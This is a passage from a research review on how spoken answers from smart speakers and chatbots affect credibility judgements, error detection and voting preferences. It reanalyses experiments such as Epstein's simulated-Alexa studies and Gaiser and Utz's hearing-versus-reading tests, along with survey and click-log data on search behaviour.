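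Participants first read a neutral biography of each candidate, about 120 words long, and said which one they would vote for. Then they clicked on questions from a written list of ten, and a synthetic voice answered each one. Some groups asked one question and others asked four or six. For example, someone who asked about relations with the United States might hear that Morrison wanted closer ties, while Shorten wanted to keep increasing trade with Russia and China. Another group heard the same answer with the names swapped. Participants then chose a candidate again.

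The researchers' main measure is vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage increase in the number of participants who would vote for the favoured candidate:

$$\text{VMP} = \frac{p' - p}{p} \times 100$$

Here *p* is the number who chose that candidate before hearing the answers, and *p′* is the number afterwards. One spoken answer produced a VMP of 43.8 per cent. If 50 of 100 people had favoured a candidate at the start, about 72 would favour him after one answer, a net shift of 22 people in 100 rather than 44. Six answers produced a VMP of 65.8 per cent, which would raise his support from 50 to about 83.

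VMP is based on a forced choice, so someone who switches from slightly preferring one candidate to slightly preferring the other counts as a whole vote gained. The participants also marked their preference on a scale from −5 to +5. One answer moved the average from 0.61 to 1.70 in the favoured candidate's direction, an effect of 0.42 standard deviations. That is a moderate change of opinion, even though VMP was 43.8 per cent.

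Only seven of the 142 people who heard one slanted answer (4.9 per cent) reported any bias. To avoid a leading question, the researchers asked whether anything had "bothered" participants and searched the replies for words such as "skewed". Some people may have noticed a slant without being bothered enough to write about it. A slant is also hard to notice in a single answer, because a statement about trade policy doesn't sound slanted unless the listener knows what it leaves out.

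On the simulated Google, a results page ordered to favour one candidate, with no snippet, had a VMP of 44.1 per cent, almost the same as one spoken answer. In the second experiment, a slanted snippet above evenly mixed results had a VMP of 38.6 per cent, while mixed results without a snippet produced no significant shift. People in that experiment typically searched for about four minutes and opened three or four pages, so they had time to find pages favouring the other candidate.

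The difference between 43.8 and 38.6 doesn't measure the protection that a list provides, because the two experiments used different elections and the snippet was much blunter than the spoken answers, stating that one person "is the better candidate". As in the medical experiment, mixed results often failed to cancel out a one-sided answer above them.

### Repeated answers and several platforms

Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, used the same two candidates and a similar simulator to study repeated exposure. Participants asked two questions, chose a candidate, then did the same twice more with new questions. The VMP was 72.1 per cent after two answers, 91.2 after four and 98.6 after six. The researchers called these shifts the largest they had seen in 12 years of such experiments.

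A VMP of 98.6 per cent doesn't mean that the answers won over 98.6 per cent of people. It means that the favoured candidate's support nearly doubled. Working back from the percentages and test statistics in the two papers gives the actual share of participants who supported him:

| Spoken answers | Year published | VMP | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | 43.8% | 51% | 74% |
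| 2 | 2025 | 72.1% | 46% | 80% |
| 4 | 2022 | 59.5% | 52% | 82% |
| 4 | 2025 | 91.2% | 46% | 88% |
| 6 | 2022 | 65.8% | 52% | 87% |
| 6 | 2025 | 98.6% | 46% | 92% |

The VMPs after six answers are 33 percentage points apart, but the final levels of support differ by only five points. Much of the gap arises because VMP is calculated by dividing by the starting number of supporters, so a group that begins with fewer supporters gets a higher score for reaching the same level. The 2022 group could not have scored 98.6 per cent even if every member had finally chosen the favoured candidate.

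Most of the change in opinion also came with the first answer. In the 2022 experiment, support rose 23 points in the group that heard one answer and 35 points in the group that heard six. People who know nothing about two candidates are most easily swayed by the first thing they hear.

The 2025 paper also includes a Google experiment, in which the VMP rose from 14.3 per cent after one search to 22.6 per cent after three. The gap between these figures and the Alexa figures doesn't show that a spoken answer is several times as persuasive as a results page, because the researchers ran the Google experiment with Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in May 2016, six months before the American election. Participants rated their familiarity with both at about 8 out of 10. They also chose from 30 real web pages, some of which favoured the other candidate, whereas the Alexa group heard only answers written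 to favour one man. Epstein and colleagues think familiarity explains the lower figures.

Other work on results pages supports that explanation. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) tested slanted results pages on topics that people knew slightly. Average familiarity with the arguments about artificial intelligence and fracking was between 3 and 4 out of 10, and the equivalents of VMP were 25.0 and 30.9 per cent. The slanted page about little-known Australians had reached 44.1 per cent. The effect of a results page was about two-thirds smaller for candidates people knew well than for candidates they barely knew. If spoken answers followed the same pattern, one answer would raise a famous candidate's support from 50 people in 100 to about 57, but nobody has tested this on the Alexa simulator.

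In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) had participants use three simulators in random order: a search results page, a feed modelled on X (formerly Twitter) and the simulated Alexa. All three favoured the same Australian candidate. The vote manipulation power (VMP) was 42.4 per cent after the first platform, 56.5 per cent after the second and 66.7 per cent after the third. Support for the candidate rose from 48 per cent to 69, 76 and then 81 per cent.

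The order was random, so some participants used the results page first and others heard the spoken answer first, with the same candidates and during the same period. Comparing these two groups would have been the fairest test so far of a slanted page against a slanted spoken answer. But the paper's main results group people by how many platforms they had used, not which ones, so they don't show how much the spoken answer contributed.

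### Noticing the bias

Teaching people to notice slanted answers might help if noticing made them resist, but the evidence is mixed. Epstein and colleagues concluded in 2022 that noticing weakens the effect of spoken answers. This surprised them, because in their work on results pages the people who reported bias had usually moved further in its direction. Their evidence came from the group that heard four answers, where the VMP was 21.7 per cent among people who reported bias and 75.0 per cent among the rest. In the group that heard six answers, the figures were 63.3 and 67.4 per cent, which was not a significant difference. In the later experiment with three platforms, people who noticed the bias again seemed to have moved further than those who did not.

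The contradiction mostly disappears when one looks at actual support, again worked out from the published percentages:

| Group | People | VMP | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers, reported bias | 36 | 21.7% | 64% | 78% |
| Four answers, did not | 117 | 75.0% | 48% | 84% |
| Six answers, reported bias | 59 | 63.3% | 51% | 83% |
| Six answers, did not | 86 | 67.4% | 53% | 90% |
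| Three platforms, reported bias | 20 | 100.0% | 40% | 80% |
| Three platforms, did not | 345 | 65.1% | 49% | 81% |

In the four-answer group, 23 of the 36 people who reported bias had favoured the candidate before hearing any answers, so only 13 were left to win over. A net five of those 13 switched, compared with 42 of 61 among people who reported no bias. Noticing the bias may have helped people resist it somewhat, but the evidence comes from just 13 people. In the three-platform experiment, the VMP of 100 per cent means that supporters rose from eight to 16 of the 20 people, and the two groups finished level.

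Participants were not randomly assigned to notice bias. Those who reported it may have been more attentive or more suspicious to begin with, and either trait could affect how much their opinions changed. A better test would warn a randomly chosen half of the participants beforehand that the answers might be slanted.

Slant is also easy to hide with a single exception. In two groups, the researchers made the second answer favour the other candidate. The share of people who reported bias fell from 23.5 to 5.1 per cent among those who heard four answers, and from 40.7 to 7.1 per cent among those who heard six. The vote manipulation power (VMP) was still 59.2 and 50.0 per cent, respectively.

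### From the simulator to a real speaker

These experiments show that a spoken answer can change which of two unfamiliar candidates people choose a few minutes later. This doesn't mean people are gullible, since someone who has read 120 words about each candidate and then learns of one real difference between them has good reason to decide on that basis. The participants couldn't have known that the researchers had swapped the names in half the answers.

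Real assistants seldom give answers like these. The researchers wrote every reply to compare the candidates and favour one of them, whereas the recorded false answers mostly came from whichever page or contribution matched the question. Such errors needn't all favour the same candidate. In the control groups that heard several answers, the slant alternated between the candidates and total support changed by no more than about 7 per cent. An assistant with unsystematic errors could therefore mislead many listeners without changing the result of an election. The results for six answers apply when a company, or a fault in its software, keeps favouring the same side.

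The participants chose again almost immediately, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long the shifts in opinion last. By polling day, a listener whose mind was changed by an answer may have forgotten it or heard others.

In 2022 Epstein and colleagues projected the effect on a real election. They supposed that 150 million Americans vote, that 10 per cent are undecided and rely on computers for answers, and that every system favours the same candidate. Using the vote manipulation power (VMP) of 39 per cent from the experiment in which snippets appeared above mixed search results, they calculated that more than 2.9 million votes would shift. The arithmetic is right, including the halving of the VMP to get the share of voters who switch. But the projection assumes that undecided Americans know as little about their own candidates as they do about Australian ones,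 and that the effect lasts until they vote.

Epstein and a colleague published the first experiments on slanted results pages in 2015. One of them, held in India just before a real election with three candidates, gives a more realistic idea of the size of the effect. Its VMP was 10.6 per cent, but Zweig calculated in *Watching the watchers* that the slanted pages had shifted only 2 to 4 per cent of all participants, depending on the candidate, which could still decide a close race. The often-quoted figure of 80 per cent came from searching many demographic subgroups for the most susceptible one, a procedure that can produce a large number by chance.

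Zweig also objected that VMP combines the effects for rival candidates, although anyone trying to sway an election would favour only one. She is right that a combined figure can hide differences between candidates. In an early experiment, the favoured candidates gained 15 votes in total, 14 of which went to the same person. Her complaint that VMP adds the effects when it should average them is less convincing for a two-candidate race, because the formula divides the combined gain by the combined starting total. The 2025 paper on repetition mentions her objection in half a sentence and notes that it was not peer reviewed, but doesn't answer it.

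Researchers at Epstein's institute in California ran all the experiments with the Alexa simulator, and they did not preregister the 2025 study of repetition. Bink's group independently found effects in the same direction in its snippet experiments, so some effect is probably real. But those experiments tested text on a screen, and people may find a claim more or less credible when they hear it.

The largest gap in these studies is that none compared a spoken answer with a mixed results page containing the same answer. That comparison would need at least three randomly assigned groups. The first would hear the answer, the second would read it in a box with nothing underneath, and the third would read it in the same box above a list that included opposing views. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of speech, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the list.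 A false statement of fact would make a better test than a choice of candidate, because researchers could count how many people ended up wrong as well as how many changed their minds.

### Search results and chatbots

In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people learned about debated topics with either a search engine or a chatbot. Attitudes stayed the same for 67.7 per cent of the search engine users and 66.3 per cent of the chatbot users. The two groups also did equally well on a measure of how much their arguments had expanded, and felt they had learned about the same amount.

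This is evidence against the idea that replacing a list with a conversation must change opinions more. It is less relevant to smart speakers, because people using a chatbot can ask for the other side, and its written reply may include both sides even if they don't ask.

Opinions do shift when researchers deliberately slant the answer. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Participants used an AI search tool that was slanted for or against the system and had either a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) also found that AI summaries on results pages can change what people think.

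The experiment on ranked-choice voting also independently supports the role of familiarity, since the slant had less effect on people who had come across the system before. It compared people who differed in their knowledge of a single topic, which is fairer than comparing Trump and Clinton with two Australians. Oddly, the slant also had less effect on people who already trusted AI, but more effect on those who believed that machines are generally objective.

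## Experiments comparing hearing an answer with reading it

Since 2020, several teams have had one group hear an answer and another read the same answer with no other results below it, to separate the effect of speech from the effect of getting only one answer. They mostly found that people believe a spoken answer slightly more than a written one, especially when the answer is wrong.

### The same search result, read or heard

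Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, ran two preregistered experiments with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. Participants received one search result for each of six questions. Half read the results, laid out like a search engine's excerpts, and the other half heard the same words in Alexa's voice. The questions covered health, simple facts such as the number of bones in the human body, and what to do in situations such as meeting a wolf. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described each answer.

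In the first experiment, listeners' ratings averaged 5.66 and readers' 5.44. In the second, the averages were 5.75 and 5.54. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small, but it was almost the same both times. Most of it came from the false answers, according to estimates from the paper's statistical models:

| | Read | Heard | Gain from speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, accurate answers | 5.73 | 5.85 | 0.12 |
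| Experiment 1, false answers | 5.16 | 5.49 | 0.33 |
| Experiment 2, accurate answers | 5.75 | 5.86 | 0.11 |
| Experiment 2, false answers | 5.25 | 5.55 | 0.30 |

The gains for accurate answers are small enough to be due to chance, but the gains for false answers are not. Readers weren't good judges either, since they rated the false answers above 5 out of 7.

Gaiser and Utz also varied the source. Some answers named a reputable source, such as an official authority or a public broadcaster, some named a weak one, such as a lifestyle magazine, and some named none. Leaving out the source did not make spoken answers seem less credible than naming a reputable one. Listeners in the first experiment rated unsourced answers 5.79, those with reputable sources 5.80, and those with weak sources 5.40. In the second experiment, unsourced answers got 5.91 and those with reputable sources 5.81. A company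 that wanted its assistant to sound credible would therefore do better to name no source than a weak one. In the 2019 news test, most of Alexa's replies had no identifiable source.

It is less clear whether readers notice a missing source. In the first experiment they rated unsourced answers lower, at 5.37, but in the second they rated them 5.58, about the same as answers from reputable sources. The paper also gives conflicting results on whether the difference between readers and listeners recurred in the second experiment. The text reports that it did not (*p* = 0.17), but one table gives a significant difference (*p* = 0.006) from fewer ratings.

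The researchers also told readers that the results came from a new search engine, and listeners that they came from a new smart speaker, so part of the gap may reflect what people think of the devices. The choice of voice may also have mattered, because people judge speakers by their accent, age and sex, and some participants probably knew Alexa's voice from home. The experiments used only that voice, so they can't show whether it or speech in general made the answers more credible. A better design would use several voices with different accents and check whether the effect appeared with each.

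Gaiser wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at IWM, a research institute in Tübingen, and defended it in March 2026. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a news item from the institute, reports that smart speaker users like the convenience and rarely question the answers. If so, even a small gain in credibility could matter, because few listeners would check a false answer.

### Wikipedia, Alexa and ChatGPT

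Alexa's answers are both spoken and conversational, and either feature could make people less critical. ChatGPT helps separate the two, because its replies are conversational but people read them. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, gave 556 and then 666 people in the UK identical passages in one of three forms. Some read what looked like a Wikipedia page, some watched ChatGPT type the passage, and some watched a video of Alexa speaking it.

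The inaccurate passages contained two to four errors each, and people could catch some of these without knowing the subject. For example, one passage recommended making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz describes another passage from this research that listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then stated that about 80 per cent of patients don't have the typical symptoms.

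In both experiments, people found the passages more credible from Alexa than from the encyclopedia page, and they were worse at telling accurate passages from inaccurate ones with Alexa. ChatGPT's results fell somewhere in between. In the first experiment, people told accurate from inaccurate passages about as well with ChatGPT as with the encyclopedia, and better than with Alexa. In the second, they did worse with ChatGPT than with the encyclopedia, and about as well as with Alexa. Anderl and colleagues concluded that listening and conversation each make errors harder to notice. The averages fit that conclusion, but the size of each effect is uncertain because ChatGPT's ranking changed between experiments.

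The second experiment also included versions with no brand names. Leaving the names out made no difference to the ratings, which is some evidence that people were rating the passages rather than Amazon or Wikipedia. When asked about sources in general, participants called online encyclopedias the most trustworthy of the three kinds, yet they gave the encyclopedia's passages the lowest credibility ratings. People who say they don't much trust voice assistants may therefore still believe a particular answer from one.

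Participants in these experiments watched a recording of someone else asking Alexa or ChatGPT about topics the researchers had chosen. Anderl and colleagues expect that a real conversation would strengthen the effect. It might, but people who asked about their own symptoms might also listen more carefully.

### Studies that found less

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) is a much larger experiment, with 2,165 American participants. Everyone read a simulated chatbot's answers to 20 questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking, and half also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, though the difference was smaller for medications and careers than for the other topics. They didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, see less risk in relying on it, or become less willing to check its answers elsewhere.

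This is useful evidence about causes because the listeners could still reread everything on the screen. The voice itself therefore seems to add some credibility. The evidence is weaker for smart speakers, which usually don't display the text.

Earlier studies differ on whether people find speech more credible than text. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 study of false stories on messaging apps that found no significant difference between audio and text, and older studies of online news in which people responded better to text. They also cite a 2021 conference talk by Ischen and colleagues, who found that people thought more about what a voice assistant told them than about what a text assistant told them. This finding conflicts with the idea that people believe speech more because they think about it less.

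Longer audio has not clearly changed opinions more than text either. In the master's thesis *How do AI-generated Podcasts Influence the Opinions of Users on Debated Topics?*, Wang (2025) gave 324 people a results page, a written AI summary or an AI-generated podcast on subjects such as whether obesity is a disease. Opinions changed most after the podcasts, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

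In a follow-up reported in *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 people both a podcast and a results page, varying which came first. They report that opinions changed more when the podcast came first, but the effect was tiny (0.10 standard deviations). In their statistical model, it comes mainly from a difference in the opinions people held before they had heard or read anything, and the order can't have caused that difference. Attitudes stayed the same for 41.6 per cent of people who started with the podcast and 41.2 per cent of those who started with the results page.

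In the follow-up, people who had heard only a podcast favouring one side moved 0.64 points further towards that side, on a seven-point scale, than people who had heard a balanced podcast. A results page ordered to favour the same side produced no such shift. But the researchers had told the podcast software to focus on sources from one side, while the results page still contained both sides in a different order. The podcast's larger effect could therefore come from leaving out the opposing side, which a written summary could also do. The result was also one of eight such comparisons, and only narrowly significant.

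### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Credibility ratings don't measure whether someone would act on an answer. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether people could detect wrong answers. They paid 525 online workers, 75 in each of seven conditions, to judge 40 answers each, accepting those they thought were correct and rejecting the rest. Workers gained 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Rejecting an answer didn't change their pay.

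The questions were real Google searches, and a program found answers to them in Wikipedia. The researchers chose questions so that exactly half the answers were wrong, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. Some workers heard only the answer. Others also heard the program's confidence, as in "I am 41 percent confident". The rest either heard or read the answer, the confidence figure, the title of the Wikipedia article and some evidence.

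| What workers received | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | not tested |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Answer, confidence and a short written-for-purpose summary | 71.3% | not tested |
| Answer, confidence and one evidence sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Answer, confidence and a long passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

People who heard only the answer made the right decision just seven percentage points more often than they would have by guessing. Stating the program's confidence added 11 points. That gain depends on the confidence figures being meaningful, and González and colleagues had adjusted them to track the program's actual accuracy more closely. If an assistant claimed 90 per cent confidence for every answer, the figure would not help listeners judge which answers to trust.

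An evidence sentence added another 7.5 points in speech. Some of that gain may have come from hearing the article's title and that the answer was from Wikipedia, since workers in the confidence condition heard neither. The longer passage, which included the same sentence, did worse than the sentence alone when heard. It did slightly better on the screen, but the paper reports *p* < 0.4 for that difference, so unless that figure is a misprint, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 7.2-point gap between hearing and reading the long passage is statistically significant.

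A single sentence, by contrast, worked about equally well whether people heard it or read it, so speech alone didn't make them worse at catching errors. This result seems to conflict with the credibility experiments, but the workers knew that many answers were wrong, had money at stake and could replay the audio as often as they liked. People who are looking for mistakes in a short answer may do as well listening as reading, but people who ask a kitchen speaker a question usually aren't looking for mistakes.

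Even with evidence, people accepted many wrong answers. Listeners accepted 40 per cent of them after hearing only the confidence figure and 34 per cent after hearing the evidence sentence too. Readers accepted 32 per cent with the sentence and 30 per cent with the long passage. With *a* as the share of correct answers that people accept and *w* as the share of wrong ones, their accuracy when half the answers are wrong is

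$$A = \frac{a + (1 - w)}{2}$$

Listeners accepted about 76 per cent of correct answers given with the confidence figure and 85 per cent of those given with the evidence sentence, according to a calculation from the published results. So the evidence sentence did more to increase acceptance of correct answers than to reduce acceptance of wrong ones.

Real assistants are wrong less than half the time, which changes what these figures mean. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and a listener accepts 85 per cent of the correct ones and 34 per cent of the wrong ones. The listener would accept 765 correct and 34 wrong answers, and reject 135 correct and 66 wrong ones. That makes 831 good decisions, fewer than the 900 from accepting every answer. People would probably reject less often as they learned that the assistant was usually right. But the example shows why suspicion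 helps only when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one, as with a question about mixing cleaning products.

### Evidence that doesn't support the answer

In 60 to 65 per cent of the errors that González and colleagues examined, the evidence sounded relevant but didn't answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the program answered Saint Anthony of Padua, with 37 per cent confidence, and quoted a sentence describing him as a Portuguese Catholic priest and Franciscan friar. The sentence doesn't connect him with adoption, but it confirms that he is a Catholic saint, which fits the question, and many workers accepted the answer.

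Another 30 to 35 per cent came from matching words. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the program answered 30 because it matched the question's wording to evidence that began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League". The sentence went on to include the American League and give the correct figure of 15 teams in each, but anyone who stopped paying attention after the first few words would think it confirmed the wrong answer.

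About 50 questions accounted for most of the errors in each condition with evidence, and about 40 of those questions were the same across those conditions. This suggests that the choice of passage matters more than whether people hear or read it. An assistant that reads out a sentence of evidence will still mislead people if it picks the sentence for relevance alone.

### Pace, memory and social cues

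A reader can slow down at a difficult sentence, skip a dull one and go back to check whether two statements agree. Speech keeps going, so a listener who stops to think about one claim may miss the next. To notice the contradiction in the appendicitis passage, for example, a listener has to remember the list of symptoms while taking in the statement about how many patients have them.

This explanation fits the drop in accuracy for the long spoken passage, which lasted 30 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for an answer with one evidence sentence. Workers who heard the long passage spent about 45 seconds on each question and did worse than those who read it, who spent only 16. Nearly 65 per cent of listeners found the passage too long, while over 85 per cent of readers thought the same text was the right length.

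The density of an answer may matter as well as its length. The specially written summaries took as long to hear as the single sentences but contained more information, and people made right decisions less often with them (71.3 per cent compared with 75.6). González and colleagues relate this to a theory of working memory in which the load depends on how much a person has to process in a given time. The result may be relevant to assistants built on large language models, which can condense several pages into one reply, because a shorter answer isn't necessarily easier to check.

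As background for these ideas, González and colleagues cite research showing that people remember less after listening than after reading, that hearing a passage again can help less than rereading it, and that concentration fades after 30 seconds to two minutes. Much of this evidence is less relevant than it looks because it comes from people learning a foreign language, who have to work harder to follow speech than a native speaker asking Alexa a question.

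Anderl and colleagues tested the effort explanation directly and found little support for it. People who heard Alexa found the passages slightly harder to follow, rating ease of understanding at 5.61 out of 7, compared with 5.97 for the encyclopedia page. But they reported about the same mental effort, 87 out of 100 compared with 86. Ease of understanding was associated with higher credibility in this study, as it usually is, so the extra difficulty should have made Alexa less believable. But people can't always report how hard they are thinking, and a listener may miss a contradiction without feeling any strain.

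Utz suggests that a second cause is social. A humanlike voice that answers questions feels like an intelligent partner, and people normally assume that a conversation partner is telling the truth. In the first experiment by Anderl and colleagues, people rated the sense of dealing with an intelligent being at 3.41 out of 7 for Alexa and 2.49 for the encyclopedia. ChatGPT scored 3.72, yet people found its passages less credible than Alexa's, so this sense can't be the whole explanation. The researchers measured these feelings but did not vary them, so the experiment can't show whether they cause belief. *Believing Anthropomorphism* supports the social explanation more firmly, because adding a voice raised accuracy ratings even when people could reread the words.

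Shorter answers and an easy way to replay them should help if the problem is pace, but a flatter voice might help more if people believe a voice because it seems like a person. Neither change would help someone who asks about adoptive parents and doesn't notice that the evidence never mentions adoption.

### Reading several results aloud

The error detection experiment suggests that reading out two or three results, to reveal disagreement that a single answer might hide, would quickly become too much for listeners. An answer with its confidence figure and one sentence of evidence took about 15 seconds. Two such answers would take about 30 seconds, which is at the lower end of the length of the passage that had lost most of the benefit of evidence. Three would take about 45 seconds, longer than that passage.

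The long passages mostly added detail from the same article, such as which actor played which part in a television series, whereas a second source might give a different answer, and the listener would then know that at least one of them was wrong. That might justify another 15 seconds of listening, particularly for a question about medicine, but González and colleagues did not test it. When they asked for suggestions, 20 to 45 per cent of the workers who gave usable feedback in the evidence conditions wanted more than one source.

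The order of the answers could also matter more in speech. On a screen, a reader can start with the second headline, but a listener has to hear the first answer before the second and may interrupt before reaching it. If people remember either the first or the last answer best, an assistant that reads two opposing views aloud would still favour the one in that position.

Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search*, reviewed how researchers have studied such biases on screens and proposed an experiment that would vary the order of spoken viewpoints. Attention is harder to measure without a screen, because eye trackers can record which results a reader looks at and for how long, but there is no equivalent for a listener. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias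 in Spoken Conversational Search*, suggest using wearable sensors to record physical signals while people listen. Both papers are research plans and don't yet show which order is fairer. A simple first test would play two passages of equal length in both orders, using the same voice, and compare listeners' results with those of people who read the passages.

Until someone runs that test, the existing results favour a short answer with one sentence of evidence, followed by more only if the listener asks. González and colleagues suggest this, and also suggest giving more detail when the software is less confident. Gaiser and Utz suggest telling listeners that sources disagree before reading any of them aloud, which would take only a few seconds and wouldn't require listeners to remember two full arguments. Optional extras help only if people use them. Gaiser makes the same point about the interactive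 checking tools proposed in her thesis, which would help only if users didn't "simply accept" the first answer they heard.

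## What people ask, check and prefer

The importance of the omitted search results depends on what people ask and whether they would have looked at the alternatives. Surveys, browsing logs and preference tests give a rough idea of both.

### What people ask

National Public Media's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2019* (2019) found that 74 per cent of the American smart speaker owners it surveyed had asked a general question in the past week and 42 per cent had asked for the news. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos cited both figures when they tested Alexa. They wrote that the 42 per cent "often" sought news, but a single request in the week was enough to count. Some of those requests were probably for edited radio bulletins.

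Those figures are now seven years old. By 2026 about a third of American adults had a smart speaker and about half used AI chatbots, according to a Pew survey reported in the Social Science Research Council's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). EMARKETER's *Smart speakers’ next growth opportunity is health* (2026) reports another survey, in which 34 per cent of smart speaker owners said they used the device for health questions, up from 26 per cent in 2024. These questions include finding a doctor as well as asking about a treatment, so the harm from a wrong answer ranges from inconvenience to danger.

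The most detailed survey is German. Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken (2025), in *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries for Sociopolitical Issues*, questioned 803 regular users of voice assistants in August and September 2022. These were 42 per cent of a larger online sample. They rated how often they asked six kinds of question, from 1 (very seldom or never) to 7 (daily):

| Kind of question | Average |
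|---|---|
| Everyday life, such as weather and traffic | 5.1 |
| Current events | 4.7 |
| Specific facts, such as the distance to the Moon | 4.2 |
| Problems and uncertainty, such as whether aluminium in deodorant is dangerous | 3.8 |
| Causes and relationships, such as the consequences of climate change | 3.8 |
| Decisions, such as the pros and cons of electric cars | 3.5 |

The survey did not measure how many people asked about politics. The closest categories are current events and causes, and both averages are high enough to suggest that political questions are not rare. Users also differed widely. When Greussing and colleagues grouped users with similar habits, the largest group, 34 per cent of users, averaged 5.6 for questions about decisions. Three other groups, together about 43 per cent, averaged below 2.

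The 34 per cent are about 15 per cent of the larger sample. They were also the most likely to think of the assistant as a person, and they gave the highest ratings to everything they might expect of it, so some of them may just tend to give high ratings. The survey took place shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and people have probably taken some of their harder questions to chatbots since then.

Greussing and colleagues then asked the users to imagine an assistant answering questions about climate change, COVID-19 or politics. On a seven-point scale of importance, users rated naming the sources 5.3, interpreting the facts impartially 5.3, and saying what is unknown or uncertain 5.2. They rated conversation lowest, at 4.4. An assistant that gives a site's name and reads an excerpt from one of its pages names its source, but often does none of the other things.

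But people who say they want sources don't necessarily use them. In Gaiser and Utz's experiments, also in Germany, listeners found answers with no source about as credible as answers from reputable sources.

### What people do with a results page

In the first four months of 2026, 68 per cent of Google searches in the United States ended without a click, according to *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), by the marketing company SparkToro. SparkToro's earlier figures were about 45 per cent in 2016, 49 per cent in 2019 and 60 per cent in 2024. Those numbers came from three different data suppliers, which makes the trend less certain. The 2024 figure is also doubtful, because the fall in clicks that SparkToro reports since then implies that it was 58.5 per cent.

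A search counts as clickless even when the person types another query, so it doesn't follow that two-thirds of searchers have no use for the list. The share of searches that ended in another query rose by 7.2 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, so much of the recent increase in clickless searches may come from people who were still looking.

Another widely used kind of figure compares clicks with and without an answer at the top of the page. *Ahrefs' Study Of 2 Million Featured Snippets* (Soulo, 2017) is the source of the claim that a featured snippet cuts clicks on the first result from 26.0 to 19.6 per cent. Soulo was head of marketing at Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving a website's search ranking. He took 100,000 search phrases and compared those that had a snippet with those that did not. This doesn't show that snippets caused the difference, because people who want a quick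 fact may click less whether or not there is a snippet. The snippet itself drew 8.6 per cent of clicks, so the top two links on a page with a snippet together got slightly more than the top link on a page without one. Soulo did find fewer clicks overall on pages with snippets, but he advised readers to treat the results with caution.

*Beyond Rankings* (2023) points out that an earlier academic analysis of snippets and clicks relied on marketing companies' blogs. Those companies don't all agree. The consultancy Perficient found slightly higher click rates on searches with snippets.

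There is now better evidence on Google's machine-written AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyses the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,065 Americans early in 2026, in which a browser extension hid the Overviews from some of them for two weeks. Ahrefs has also followed its snippet figure with one for AI Overviews, in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*.

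| Study | Measure | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soulo (snippets) | First result's share of clicks | 26.0% | 19.6% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits leading to a click on a result | 15% | 8% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks on ordinary results per search | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Ahrefs | First result's click rate | 3.7% (forecast) | 1.6% |

Only the experiment can show cause and effect. Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the length and wording of the queries, but they collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so they must have misclassified some pages. Ahrefs had to forecast what would have happened without Overviews, based on informational searches without them. Clicks on the first result had also fallen by about half in those searches.

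In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported that the Overviews reduced clicks by 39.8 per cent and increased searches without any click by 34.5 per cent. An answer at the top of the page therefore makes people consult other pages less, so a results page with such an answer is already partly like a smart speaker. Yet people who had lost the Overviews gave about the same ratings for the quality of their results and the ease of finding information as people who still had them. Having to look through the list doesn't seem to have bothered them much, at least at a desktop computer.

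A missing click is hard to interpret in any of these studies. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft watched recordings of searches and decided whether each person had found what they wanted. They rated 53 per cent of 1,895 searches without a click as successful and 47 per cent as unsuccessful. Of the searches with a click, 6.5 per cent were unsuccessful. Microsoft deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these rates aren't typical, but they show that some people leave without clicking because they have found what they wanted and others because they haven't.

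The judges relied on users' behaviour, so they would probably have counted a search as a success if someone read a false answer and left satisfied. Click data also don't show what people read on the results page without clicking. The ABC News headline below the coup snippet could have warned a reader who never opened the article, but the logs would have recorded only a search without a click.

### Which answers people check

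For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (2025), Wardle, Urbani and Wang observed 27 people in 2024 as they looked up health questions on Google, ChatGPT and Alexa and talked through what they were doing. Seventeen said they wouldn't normally ask Alexa health questions. Eight said short spoken answers were convenient for low-stakes questions or simple tasks such as checking the weather. The more serious the health problem, the more likely people were to say they would check several sources.

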